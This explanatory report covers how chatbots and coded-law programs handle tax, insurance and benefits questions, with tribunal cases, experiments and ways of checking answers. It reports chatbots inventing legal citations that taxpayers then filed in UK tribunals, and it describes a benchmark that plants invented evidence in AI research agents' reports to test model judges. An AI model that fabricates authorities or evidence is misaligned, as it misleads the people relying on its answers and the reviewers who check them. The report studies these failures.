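Jackie Davalos learned from a collections agency that she owed a Washington hospital $22,604 for an emergency visit two years earlier. The hospital had wrongly recorded her as uninsured. When she and her partner, Walter Kerr, disputed the bill, the hospital's parent company removed one medication charge and asked for the rest. Kerr then gave the records to Claude, which suggested that the hospital might have broken several laws on debt and insurance. He used many of its arguments in a letter to executives, and the hospital soon waived the whole bill.

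Ariel Levinson-Waldman, who heads a legal aid center in Washington, reviewed a summary of the dispute and found that Claude was only partly right. Some of the requirements it cited apply to insurers or outside debt collectors, not hospitals. It also did not mention other options the couple may have had.

The success therefore isn't good evidence that the legal analysis was correct. The hospital says it dropped the debt once it had updated information, and a letter to its executives might have achieved that with weaker arguments or none. But Kerr says Claude's suggestions encouraged the couple to continue, so the advice may well have saved them the remaining balance despite its errors.

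In another case, Michelle Maziar was trying to collect $3,140 from her insurer, Anthem, which had approved a claim in 2023 but never paid it. ChatGPT suggested contacting the state insurance commissioner, among other steps. But her former employer, the city of Atlanta, is self-insured, meaning it pays employees' claims with its own money and Anthem only administers the plan. Nicole Broadhurst, a professional patient advocate, reviewed a later repeat of the conversation and agreed with much of the advice. But she noted that a state commissioner couldn't help with this kind of plan and that ChatGPT hadn't asked who was responsible for it. Anthem has since paid in full and blamed the delay on an error.

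A third patient, Joel Bachar, paid $1,170 for an MRI scan and later asked ChatGPT about the bill again. It answered that his plan had applied the benefit correctly. The insurer says it did process the claim correctly, so the answer may have been right, but Julien Nakache, whose company sells help with medical bills, objected that ChatGPT didn't have enough information to know.

Publishers choose stories like these because they find them interesting, and their choices differ. OpenAI's report includes a patient in Seattle who used ChatGPT to collect medical studies for an appeal and won coverage of a treatment through arbitration. The newspaper chose a mixture of successes and disappointments. Neither selection shows what share of disputes chatbots help to win, or how many patients would have won without one. People who follow wrong advice and pay a bill without complaint are unlikely to appear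 in either.

### Invented cases in tax tribunals

In the UK, chatbots have caused problems in appeals against decisions by HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. The First-tier Tribunal hears most of these appeals, and the Upper Tribunal reviews its decisions.

The best-known case is Harber v HMRC from 2023. HMRC penalised Felicity Harber for failing to report that she owed capital gains tax on a property she had sold. She represented herself and relied on nine earlier decisions that an AI had made up, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Be wary of unverified AI-generated content in litigation* (2024). The tribunal found that she had no reasonable excuse for not notifying HMRC and upheld the penalty.

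Similar cases followed. By January 2026, Cattell (2026), in *AI at the tax tribunal*, could discuss three from the First-tier Tribunal alone.

In a case before the Upper Tribunal, HMRC wanted Marc Gunnarsson to repay £12,918 in coronavirus support for the self-employed. Gunnarsson had no lawyer and used a chatbot to help write his argument, which cited three decisions that didn't exist. HMRC noticed that they were fake, as Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer’s failed appeal against HMRC* reports. The tribunal decided for HMRC because Gunnarsson had worked for a limited company and was not self-employed at the relevant time, as ICAS's *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI* explains.

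Professionals can make the same mistake. In *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), HMRC asked the First-tier Tribunal to throw out Elden's appeal, partly over inaccurate use of AI. Ross Martin, a UK tax information service, says the unchecked AI material came from Elden's accountants, a regulated firm. The tribunal criticized the material as a risk to fair proceedings but let the appeal continue.

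Omar Rafique, a former restaurateur whom HMRC held liable for his company's VAT penalties, repeatedly sent the tribunal AI-written letters citing made-up cases and ignored its instructions. In 2026 the tribunal refused to reopen his appeal, Ross Martin reports. He avoided a charge of contempt of court, according to City AM's *Tax judge criticises ‘fabricated AI cases’ cited in appeal against HMRC*.

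AI probably didn't change the result in any of these cases. Harber and Gunnarsson had weak cases on the facts, and Rafique had broken the tribunal's rules in other ways. The false citations wasted time and exposed the people who used them to criticism or more serious consequences.

Court reports also give a distorted picture of which errors are common. An opponent in a lawsuit looks up every case the other side cites, so an invented one is likely to be discovered. Nobody checks a chatbot's answer to someone like Jill in the same way, so a missed deduction may never be noticed.

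### Who pays for an error

The taxpayer is responsible for the return, whatever a chatbot advised. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office within the IRS, warned people not to rely solely on AI-generated tax advice. Someone who pays too little still owes the difference, usually with interest. An error of $2,000, about the average in the newspaper's test, is too small to trigger the 20 percent penalty for a substantial understatement, but a separate penalty for negligence can apply to an error of any size.

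Woock expects that tax software or an accountant would catch most of the errors in NerdWallet's test when the person files. For example, Jill would probably learn about her charitable deduction then and get back any extra tax she had paid during the year.

Errors in planning are harder to undo. For example, a chatbot suggested to a NerdWallet writer that selling investments at a loss after the end of the year could still lower that year's tax. Anyone who followed this advice would have sold too late, and amending the return wouldn't help.

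A mistake about health subsidies can lead to a larger bill, because the government pays them in advance based on expected income. Suppose Jill buys marketplace insurance in 2026 and a chatbot tells her to report her taxable income of $50,910. The premium tax credit uses a broader definition of income that includes all of her Social Security and her tax-exempt interest, which brings her total to $73,600. That is above the $62,600 limit for a single person, so she isn't entitled to any credit.

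If the benchmark plan for someone Jill's age costs $1,000 a month and the marketplace accepts the lower income, the government will pay her insurer about $6,930 over the year, and she will have to repay all of it with her tax return. The marketplace might catch the mistake first, because it compares reported incomes with government records. Households under the income limit also have to repay any excess in full, because repayments are no longer capped.

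## Experiments in turning rules into programs

In most of the tests so far, the model reads the text and also does the calculation. The alternative is to let the model read and have a program calculate. Researchers have tried three designs:

- The model translates both the law and the facts of a case into a program.
- Experts code the law in advance, and the model translates only the facts.
- The model fills in the inputs of an existing calculation engine, as in PolicyEngine's test with its own calculator.

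Coded law is much older than language models. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, traces it to a 1986 version of the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes rules and facts and the computer works out what follows. Since 2018, governments in New Zealand, Denmark, France and New South Wales have coded some of their rules or drafted new ones with coding in mind, though *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that most of this work is still being piloted.

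### One provision as a program

The cap on the federal deduction for state and local taxes is short enough to show in full. This Python version for 2025 follows code that a model wrote for Han and colleagues:

```
def deduction(taxes_paid, income, separate_return):
    cap       = 20000  if separate_return else 40000
    threshold = 250000 if separate_return else 500000
    floor     = 5000   if separate_return else 10000
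    reduced   = cap - 0.30 * max(income - threshold, 0)
    return min(taxes_paid, max(reduced, floor))
```

Suppose a couple filing jointly has an income of $550,000 and paid $38,000 in state and local taxes. Their income is $50,000 above the threshold, so the cap falls by $15,000 to $25,000, and they can deduct only that amount.

If the model had left out the floor, the program would still be right for this couple and for any other joint return with income up to $600,000. But it would give a couple with an income of $650,000 a deduction of −$5,000 instead of $10,000. The model can also enter facts incorrectly. If it enters the first couple's return as separate, even a correct program will give them a deduction of $5,000 instead of $25,000.

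As a shortcut, the original code also uses adjusted gross income instead of the modified adjusted gross income in the rule, with a comment that treats the two as roughly equal. They are the same for most people, but someone with a high income and untaxed foreign earnings could get too large a deduction.

### The Prolog experiments on SARA

In *Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (which has also appeared as *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*), Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) compared the first two designs with direct calculation on SARA's 100 tax cases. They counted an answer as correct only if it was right to the dollar.

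In the first design, the model got the statutes and the case as plain text and wrote a Prolog program covering both. The second design used the hand-coded statutes that come with SARA, so the model translated only the facts. The model also saw five worked translations of other cases, which OpenAI's o4-mini chose by ranking the other 99 cases by how similar their logic was to the logic of the case at hand.

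A program that failed to run, produced output in the wrong format or took longer than ten seconds counted as a refusal. In the estimate of the average cost per return, a refusal costs $270, the price of an average filing. As before, an overpayment costs its full amount, and a substantial underpayment (above both $5,000 and 10 percent of the correct tax) costs 20 percent of the amount underpaid. Smaller underpayments cost nothing.

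A company that charged the average price for the service would break even if it paid for its customers' errors and sent refused cases to a professional. The average leaves out the cost of running the models, which was under $1 per question, and the cost of coding the statutes and examples by hand.

The study covered four pairs of chat and reasoning models, plus GPT-5. Each cell for the larger models shows correct answers, wrong answers and average cost. The rest of the 100 cases were refusals.

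| Model | Calculates directly | Translates law and facts | Translates facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 22 / 78 / $739 | 11 / 43 / $2,099 | 78 / 18 / $469 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 74 / 26 / $304 | 38 / 10 / $250 | 40 / 16 / $379 |
| GPT-4.1 (chat) | 48 / 52 / $533 | 39 / 31 / $229 | 87 / 8 / $248 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 56 / 44 / $6,432 | 75 / 15 / $47 | 81 / 13 / $60 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / $299 | 53 / 13 / $123 | 86 / 9 / $16 |

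Having the model translate everything lowered the number of correct answers for every model here except o3. It also lowered the number of wrong answers, because many bad programs didn't run. The smaller models, with 32 or 70 billion parameters, got only one or two cases right this way. Llama 3.3's average cost was about $252,000 per return, with an even larger margin of error. A few absurdly large overpayments probably account for most of that average, and the programs have no check for implausible tax bills.

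With the experts' rules, the chat model gave more correct answers than its reasoning counterpart in three of the four pairs. The exception was Qwen2.5, with 42 correct answers against its counterpart's 47. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may be trained to work through the steps that Prolog would carry out anyway, which interferes with copying facts into a fixed form. When GPT-4.1 was given five random examples instead of similar ones, its correct answers fell from 87 to 71 and its average cost rose to $5,459.

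The researchers also tried running a method twice and refusing to answer unless the two results agreed. For GPT-4.1 with the experts' rules, this cut wrong answers from 8 to 5 and the average cost from $248 to $40. When GPT-4.1's direct answer had to match the program's, there were no wrong answers, but 53 cases went unanswered.

For GPT-5, the second attempt cut wrong answers from 9 to 6, but the average cost rose from $15.78 to $29.28. The $13.50 increase is exactly the cost of five more refusals per 100 cases. The second attempt therefore saved nothing on errors, presumably because the errors it removed were underpayments too small to count. The formula's weakness is that it assigns no cost to an underpayment of $4,000, although the taxpayer still owes the money. GPT-5's average of $15.78 therefore underestimates what errors would cost in practice, though the ranking of the methods is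 still informative.

### Getting a model to code the rules

The second design requires someone to write the law as code first, which is slow. Han and colleagues note that Direct File, the IRS's filing system, took more than two years and at least $16 million to build. Several groups have therefore tested whether models can write this code.

Georgetown University researchers tried this on SNAP and Medicaid rules from seven states between June 2024 and February 2025. Their models, GPT-4o and chatbots running GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments:

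1. The models answered questions about eligibility.
2. GPT-4o summarized the rules from official policy documents.
3. GPT-4o filled in a template with values such as income limits, which the researchers compared with values they had verified by hand.
4. GPT-4o wrote code to determine eligibility, and the researchers judged its accuracy, logic and coverage without a numerical score.

In the first experiment, two people graded the answers from 1 to 5. Answers about who is eligible for a program averaged 2.0 for completeness, compared with 3.1 for answers about a single criterion. A model asked to code all of a program's rules at once may well leave things out too. The answers were least up to date and least specific to the state when the models had to compare an income with a limit. The graders weren't experts on the states' policies, so the scores are rough. The researchers concluded that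 models did better at coding with detailed prompts and simple rules, and that complex rules still required outside documents and repeated human review.

*Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant, Nabi and colleagues, 2025) reports more specific results for health insurance. The first test used a simplified policy that pays cash during a hospital stay and nine questions about whether it covers a claim. The models answered directly, coded the policy and the claims in Prolog without help, or coded the policy with guidance from experts. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

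| Model | Answers directly | Codes without help | Codes with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (preview version in the first two columns) | 88 | 89 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 60 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 63 | 73 |

Most models did worse when they wrote code without help. In some programs, DeepSeek-R1 joined exclusions with "and" when the policy meant "or", so that a claim would be excluded only if the person had been injured in an excluded activity and was also at least 80. Many programs were too ambiguous to run, so the researchers had to work out by hand what they implied.

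The guidance listed the facts that every claim would contain. But in this version the researchers also tested the programs with claims already written in Prolog, so the models no longer had to translate the facts. That probably explains some of the improvement to 100 percent.

The researchers then tested the models on two fertility coverages from a real student health plan, using 20 claims. Even with guidance, only o1 did well, scoring 95 percent on one coverage and 87 percent on the other. The other three models scored between 37 and 72 percent. Under the plan, women aged 39 and over need a hormone test from the past six months, and from age 40 all their earlier results must also be below a limit. GPT-4o coded the rule for age 40 but left out the one for age 39. OpenAI's o3-mini took an exception for women with premature ovarian failure and applied it to every woman aged 40 or over.

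The programs also contained plain programming mistakes, such as an unclosed parenthesis. These are much less dangerous, because the program stops and nobody gets a wrong decision.

### From single rules to whole tax forms

Current models can turn much more than a single insurance coverage into code. Han and colleagues had them translate 26 federal and state tax forms, with their instructions, into Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The finished program has more than 10,000 lines of code, with one function for each calculated line of a form.

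The models wrote the program from the instructions, ran it on sample returns from the free tax program OpenTaxSolver, and used the failures to correct it. Han and colleagues used the TaxCalcBench returns only for the final test. The table gives the percentage of 2025 returns that were exactly right.

| Model | Calculates directly, with web search | Program, first version | Program after debugging |
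|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66 | 95 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 |

The last column shows ordinary debugging, in which the model revises the whole program. Han and colleagues' method, which points the model to the individual function that failed, also reached 100 percent with GPT-6 but did worse with both Claude models (85 and 72.5 percent). With GPT-5.5, it reached 95 percent, compared with 37.5 percent for ordinary debugging.

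The comparison with direct calculation is not exact. The scores for programs are all multiples of 2.5 percent, which fits 40 returns, while the scores for direct calculation fit 50. Still, if GPT-6's program had failed on all ten missing returns, it would have got 80 percent right, well above 66 percent. The test shows that a model can code the rules, but it supplies every fact in structured form, so it doesn't show whether the model can read a taxpayer's documents.

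### How one wrong line spreads

A program applies each rule the same way every time, including any rule the model mistranslated. In Han and colleagues' test on 2024 returns, GPT-5.5 miscoded the line of Form 1040 that gives the refund. Its program got 91 percent of lines right but only 35 percent of returns, because everyone due a refund got a wrong result.

Other errors affect fewer people and are harder to notice. On Virginia's form, Claude Opus 5.5's program left out the final colon in the label it used to look up the spouse's date of birth. It never found the date, so no spouse got the exemption for being 65 or older.

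Han and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with reference code. Computer-checked proofs showed that 43 always gave the same result as the reference. Six of the other seven contained errors. In the seventh case, the reference code wrongly gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

A program can score perfectly on sample returns and still contain such errors. The TaxCalcBench returns ran only about 73 percent of the program's branches, the alternative paths it takes for different facts, and the sample returns used for debugging ran 44 percent. The missing floor in the earlier example would be in an untested branch if no test couple earned more than $600,000.

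Once someone finds a faulty line in a program, correcting it fixes that error for everyone who uses the program, but a model that calculates each return from scratch may have no single line to correct.

### Provisions with more than one reading

Whoever turns a law into a program also has to decide what the law means. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) had GPT-4o turn section 121 of the tax code into a program. This section lets people exclude from tax up to $250,000 of profit from selling their home, or $500,000 for a qualifying couple. People who lived there for less than two years can get part of the exclusion if they had to move for certain reasons, such as a job.

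In the test case, a man has owned and lived in a house since 1996. He marries in January 1999, his wife moves in, and they sell a year later because her job has moved. One reading of the statute allows him the full $250,000 exclusion and his wife half of that, for a total of $375,000. Another allows the couple $500,000. The statute refers to whichever limit "is applicable" without specifying which. An IRS regulation has since adopted the first reading, but a model given only the statute would have no basis for selecting either reading.

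GPT-4o's code contained only one of the readings, so it couldn't reveal the conflict. It also had three other errors:

- It reduced the exclusion according to how long people had lived in the house, when it should have used the shortest of three periods.
- It reduced the exclusion even for people who met the full two-year test.
- It let one spouse's history count for both.

The researchers found these errors by using GPT-5 to compare the code with a separate version by the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky. Without that version, they might have missed the errors. GPT-4o found the conflict by reading only when the prompt quoted the ambiguous phrase, and adding the Prolog code to the prompt didn't help. A model that reads code is still predicting an answer, so a program's benefits come only from running it.

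Important rules can also be outside a law's main text. Bae coded the rules that decide whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise and compared the results with listed companies' annual reports. For 2015 to 2017, the program agreed with 83 to 86 percent of the reports when it left out one transitional provision. Adding the provision, which let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, raised agreement to 89 to 90 percent. One sentence in the provision can be read two ways, which give different results in 189 cases. The companies' reports matched Bae's reading in 130 of those cases and the other reading in 59.

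### Open-textured terms

Some legal terms are hard to code because they deliberately leave room for judgment. German insurers, for instance, can stop a hospital from offering certain operations if they have "justified substantial doubts" that it will perform the required number, which is itself easy to code. Bae found that among hospital sites below that number, the share allowed to continue rose from 34 to 64 percent over the years studied.

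Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that checks notices from CalFresh, California's version of the food-benefits program SNAP. OpenAI's o1 translated the state's rules and the county's reason for its decision into logic. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true, then checked whether the reason supported the decision under the rules.

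In one case, San Diego County ended the benefits of a person living alone. The person earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits. The total of $2,678.41 was above the $2,082 limit, so the solver accepted the county's explanation. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

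They did this with 50 cases, ten in each of five categories. The solver was right 90 percent of the time on student status and every time on income, residency, citizenship and resources. It was worse at identifying the provision involved, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly named provisions.

This was an easy test, because few caseworkers would cite too high an income as a reason to approve someone. A faulty notice is more likely to use the wrong income or limit, and the researchers didn't test such errors. They also point out that the system checks whether an explanation is legally adequate, not whether the decision is correct.

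The San Diego case also depended on a judgment that the solver didn't make. California counts only income that a recipient can reasonably expect to receive. The recipient said at the hearing that the unemployment benefits might end that month, and without them their income would have been $728.11, far below the limit. Before the total could be compared with the limit, somebody had to decide whether the benefits were certain enough to count.

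### Reviewing the rules once

The usual reply to these objections is that experts can review a coded rule once, and it can then be applied to everyone. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that models translate the law, formal systems verify the translation and people settle what remains. The checked rules would go into shared libraries that record every version, much as programmers share code.

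The case for turning rules into programs is strong when the rules apply to many people. A CPA checked all 3,142 rules in TaxLab's system, and that work would be the same for 55 returns or five million. Nobody could check five million separate chatbot answers as carefully. For a rare provision or a single contract, reviewing the program may take more work than having an expert calculate the answer.

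The review also has to find the errors, and a reviewer who misreads the law the same way the programmer did will approve the mistake. Bae therefore compares programs with independent records. Bae also describes a study in which legally trained people coded the Australian Copyright Act and got different results unless they had first agreed on the key terms. This suggests that a second person should code the difficult provisions independently instead of only reading the first version.

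One review is also not enough when the law changes every year. In a comparison by Bae, using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1 percent on half of the invented US returns. Many yearly changes affect only parameters, though, and a reviewer can check a new table of parameters much faster than a new program.

The facts, however, are new in every case. Even when Jurayj and colleagues gave the models correct rules, the five in the table got 8 to 18 cases out of 100 wrong. Those errors came from translating the facts, so further review of the rules would not have prevented them.

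## Ways to check an answer when no answer key exists

Someone who asks a model about a real case doesn't know the right amount, so they have no reference answer to compare with the model's. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Ordinary tax programs have it too, so some of the methods for checking answers predate chatbots.

### Changing one fact and asking again

Metamorphic testing compares two outputs of the same program, so the tester only has to know how the second should relate to the first. For example, nobody knows how many results a search engine should return for "tax credit", but adding a third word should not produce more of them.

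For *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022), Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues worked with tax experts to write 16 relations, based on IRS publications, that should hold between the results of similar returns. One is that a taxpayer aged 65 or over should never get a smaller refund than a younger one whose return is otherwise identical. Their tool generates a taxpayer, changes the relevant fact and runs the tax program on both versions. It records a failure if the results break the relation by more than a dollar.

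Researchers tested the 2018 to 2021 versions of OpenTaxSolver. In 2020, a couple filing jointly couldn't get the Earned Income Tax Credit with an income above $56,844, so entering an amount for the credit should not have changed their refund. In the 2020 version, entering an amount changed the refund in every test because the program didn't check the income limit. The program also gave the credit to most of the test taxpayers who were married and filing separately, even though the law excluded them that year.

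The relation for separate filers stopped being true in 2021, because the law began to let some of them claim the credit. Nobody had corrected the code, but it now behaved as the researchers expected. Someone still using the 2020 relation would have reported a bug that no longer existed.

The premium tax credit shows how much law a tester needs to know. Take the household of four in 2026 again, with a benchmark premium of $24,000 a year:

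| Income | Correct credit | Credit if the model ignores the income limit |
|---|---|---|
| $127,000 | $11,351 | $11,351 |
| $128,000 | $11,251 | $11,251 |
| $129,000 | $0 | $11,152 |

A tester who expects a small raise to have a small effect would reject the correct answers and accept the wrong ones. Both columns satisfy the relation "more income never increases the credit", but that relation is false for some poorer families. In a state that hasn't expanded Medicaid, a family of four with an income of $32,000 is below the poverty guideline and generally gets no credit, but with $33,000 it can get one.

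The relation about age also has an exception, because a worker without children loses the Earned Income Tax Credit at 65, which can lower the refund. The exception doesn't affect the OpenTaxSolver tests, because the user enters the credit amount. But a chatbot that calculates the credit itself could give a correct answer that violates the relation.

The method can find provisions a chatbot missed if the user knows enough law. In The Finance Buff's test, Jill owes $1,640 in tax if she gives $1,500 to charity and should owe $1,910 if she gives nothing. Three chatbots answered $1,910 even though she had made the gift. If they had given the same answer without the gift, the user would have seen that it had no effect and could have looked up whether it should. But the chatbots that subtracted the deduction too early would probably have passed this check, since their answer of $1,411 is also lower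 than $1,910.

The same approach can reveal when a model has assumed a fact it wasn't given. Suppose a family asks about its subsidy without mentioning insurance at work. The family can ask twice more, first saying that nobody has an offer of insurance at work, then that one parent has an affordable offer for the whole family. If the first reply matches the original answer and the second is zero, the model had probably assumed that there was no offer. The user still has to think of the missing fact. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues describe an earlier study by the National Taxpayer Advocate in which several tax programs for 2005 never asked about special relief for victims of Hurricane Katrina. A tester who changes only the facts a program asks for would miss that omission.

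Comparing two versions of a case that differ in one fact usually misses errors that affect both. If a model uses the outdated 9.5 percent rate, for example, it will calculate that an extra $1,000 of income lowers the credit by $95 instead of $99.60, which looks reasonable. Because a language model's answers can vary between runs, a tester should run each version several times before concluding that the changed fact caused the difference. The paired insurance claims in InsClaimBench avoid most of these problems only because experts had already worked out how each change should affect the answer.

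### Comparing runs and models

If two answers to the same question give different amounts, at least one is wrong. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three leading models of 2024 answered 500 difficult legal questions 20 times each. They changed their answers to some questions even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model most repeatable. Asking twice takes little effort, and a user who gets different answers has reason to look further.

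Agreement across runs is much weaker evidence, because a model that learned the 9.5 percent rate and never saw the adjusted one may well use the unadjusted rate in all 20 runs.

Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those built by different companies. Checking one of the best models against another may therefore be a less independent test than it seems.

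The overlap was larger in a test on Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, and models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. The models had no web access, which may have increased the overlap because they couldn't look up what none of them had learned.

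Suppose two models are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and each wrong answer is picked at random from three wrong options, an answer they agree on is right 98 percent of the time. But if both are wrong on 12 percent of questions, and they pick the same wrong option in 87 percent of those cases, an answer they agree on is right only 87 percent of the time. A user who compares their answers would then miss about half of each model's errors.

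Two models that agree on an exact dollar amount, such as $1,910, have probably used the same method, because they are unlikely to match by luck. The method can still be wrong, as it was for Jill, and a vote among the four chatbots would have confirmed the wrong figure.

Comparing two different methods seems more promising than comparing two runs of one method. When Jurayj and colleagues checked GPT-4.1's direct answers against a program, they eliminated all of its wrong answers but also caused many refusals.

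### Asking a model to judge the answer

In most of the tests described so far, a model judge has a reference answer or a list of required points, and with that help it can grade quite well. Manrique and colleagues' judge, which compared free-text answers with expert-approved ones, ranked the 15 models much as human experts did.

Without a reference answer, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge and the answer itself. An answer can seem responsive and still be wrong. In the Colombian test, models whose free-text answers were more relevant to the question tended to be less correct (rank correlation −0.46). The judge may also make the same mistake as the model it is grading. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked wrong answers as correct whenever they would have given the same answers themselves.

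Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested how well judges notice invented evidence and other faults. They took AI research agents' work records and final reports and had a model insert one fault into each. Two people checked that the fault appeared only in the altered version. A judge then scored both versions separately and succeeded only if it scored the original higher.

One of the questions was how to find your marginal tax rate. The altered version includes the claim that a recent Congressional Budget Office study found that over 60 percent of taxpayers get their rate wrong by at least one bracket. None of the agent's sources contained this finding.

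The table gives the success rates, in percent, for five of the 14 judges. The first column combines invented evidence with relevant evidence that the agent left out, because Wang and colleagues' main results don't separate the two.

| Judge | Invented or omitted evidence in the reasoning | All faults in the reasoning | All faults in the final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 45.7 | 46.5 |
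| GPT-5-mini | 36.6 | 37.1 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.5 | 24.1 | 32.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.1 | 19.3 | 35.0 |

No judge did better than 38 percent in the first column. Equal scores count as a failure, so a judge that gave both versions 4 out of 5 failed even if it had detected signs of a problem in one of them. The prompts also asked for ratings of qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, not for a list of unsupported claims. The results are good evidence that an overall quality score is a poor way to detect invented evidence, but weaker evidence about what a judge could find if asked to look for it.

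Judges did better on narrower tasks. When they rated one step of the reasoning at a time, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37.1 to 55.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1 to 55.4 percent. Sadowski and Chudziak's check for contradictions also worked fairly well with a specific question. For a tax or subsidy calculation, a judge could list every fact the model used and quote the user's words for each one. That should expose many invented assumptions, but it wouldn't reveal a missed provision if the judge didn't know about it either.

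### Having people review a sample

SNAP, the US food-assistance program, has a large system for checking calculations that have no answer key. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *SNAP Quality Control*, states review about 50,000 cases a year, and the department reviews about half of those again. Reviewers interview the household and check its circumstances against other sources, so they can find unreported income that someone couldn't find by only rereading a chatbot conversation.

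The main result is the payment error rate, which is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid. It was 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion, in fiscal year 2025 (USDA 2026), down from 10.93 percent the year before (USDA 2025). The 2025 rate excludes errors of $57 a month or less (Congressional Research Service, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, 2025). It also includes mistakes by recipients, so it doesn't measure how often caseworkers misapply the rules and isn't directly comparable to a model's error rate on a test.

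The system has weaknesses that a company reviewing its chatbot's answers would share. APHSA, an association of state and local human services agencies, points out in *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026) that the payment error rate leaves out denied applications. A family that a state wrongly turned away therefore doesn't affect the rate, though states review denials in a separate sample.

Reviewers can also skew the results. In 2015, USDA's Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) visited eight states to look for such bias. FNS's *SNAP QC Update* gives the example of reviewers who examine a case more closely only when it seems to contain an error. They may find reasons to drop that error, but they won't find errors they missed in other cases. The results also take months to appear. The fiscal 2025 rate came out in June 2026, almost nine months after the year ended.

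Much more money now depends on these reviews. A 2025 law makes states with error rates of 6 percent or more pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of their SNAP benefits, starting in October 2027 in most cases. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) counts 35 states that may have to pay in the first year. States therefore want to catch errors before they pay out benefits, but they don't have enough staff to recheck every case.

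Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways to choose what to recheck, using federal review data from 2024:

- A statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and staff search the riskiest ones.
- A language model reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay stub.
- Staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search risky cases that have no flags.

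In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) started at 6 percent or more. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6 percent, compared with 25 for risk scores and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined method and risk scores succeeded, risk scores typically took about seven times as much staff time.

Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80 percent of the errors visible in a file and that 80 percent of its flags would be right. No language model read any case files for this study. Staff would need five minutes per flag and would correct 80 percent of the real errors flagged. In an ordinary search, they would need ten minutes for each part of a case and have a 50 percent chance of correcting any errors in it. Staff would therefore correct about 7.7 errors in an hour of checking flags (12 × 0.8 × 0.8). In an hour of ordinary searching, they would correct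 the errors in at most three parts of a case, and usually far fewer because most parts contain none.

Much of the sevenfold difference therefore comes from the assumptions. When Chohlas-Wood varied them one at a time, though, the combined method remained cheaper in most places, so the idea is worth testing on real files.

The limits of the flags are more certain than the savings. AI can't flag income from a job that appears nowhere in the file. In the simulation, flags quickly brought California below 6 percent, but Massachusetts ran out of flags before reaching that level. Any check that uses only what the user typed has the same limit.

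### How many cases to review

Checking risky cases helps find errors, but measuring how common errors are requires a random sample. If a share p of all answers is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all correct is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1 percent and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. A reviewer who finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. For any large sample of n cases with no errors, this limit is approximately 3 ÷ n.

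| Random cases reviewed, all correct | Upper limit for the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If reviewers find one error in a sample of 300 answers, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6 percent. Such limits assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 300 answers puts the limit at about 2 percent. A plausible calculation is easy to approve, so reviewers should work out the answer themselves before looking at the model's.

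Rare types of case need their own samples. Suppose a chatbot gets every answer wrong for a group that makes up 0.2 percent of its users. A random sample of 300 users has a 55 percent chance of containing nobody from that group, yet among a million users, 2,000 would get a wrong answer. If the group makes up 2 percent of users, the sample will contain about six of them, and six correct answers show only that the group's error rate is probably below 39 percent. To show that the rate is probably below 1 percent, reviewers need about 300 cases from that group.

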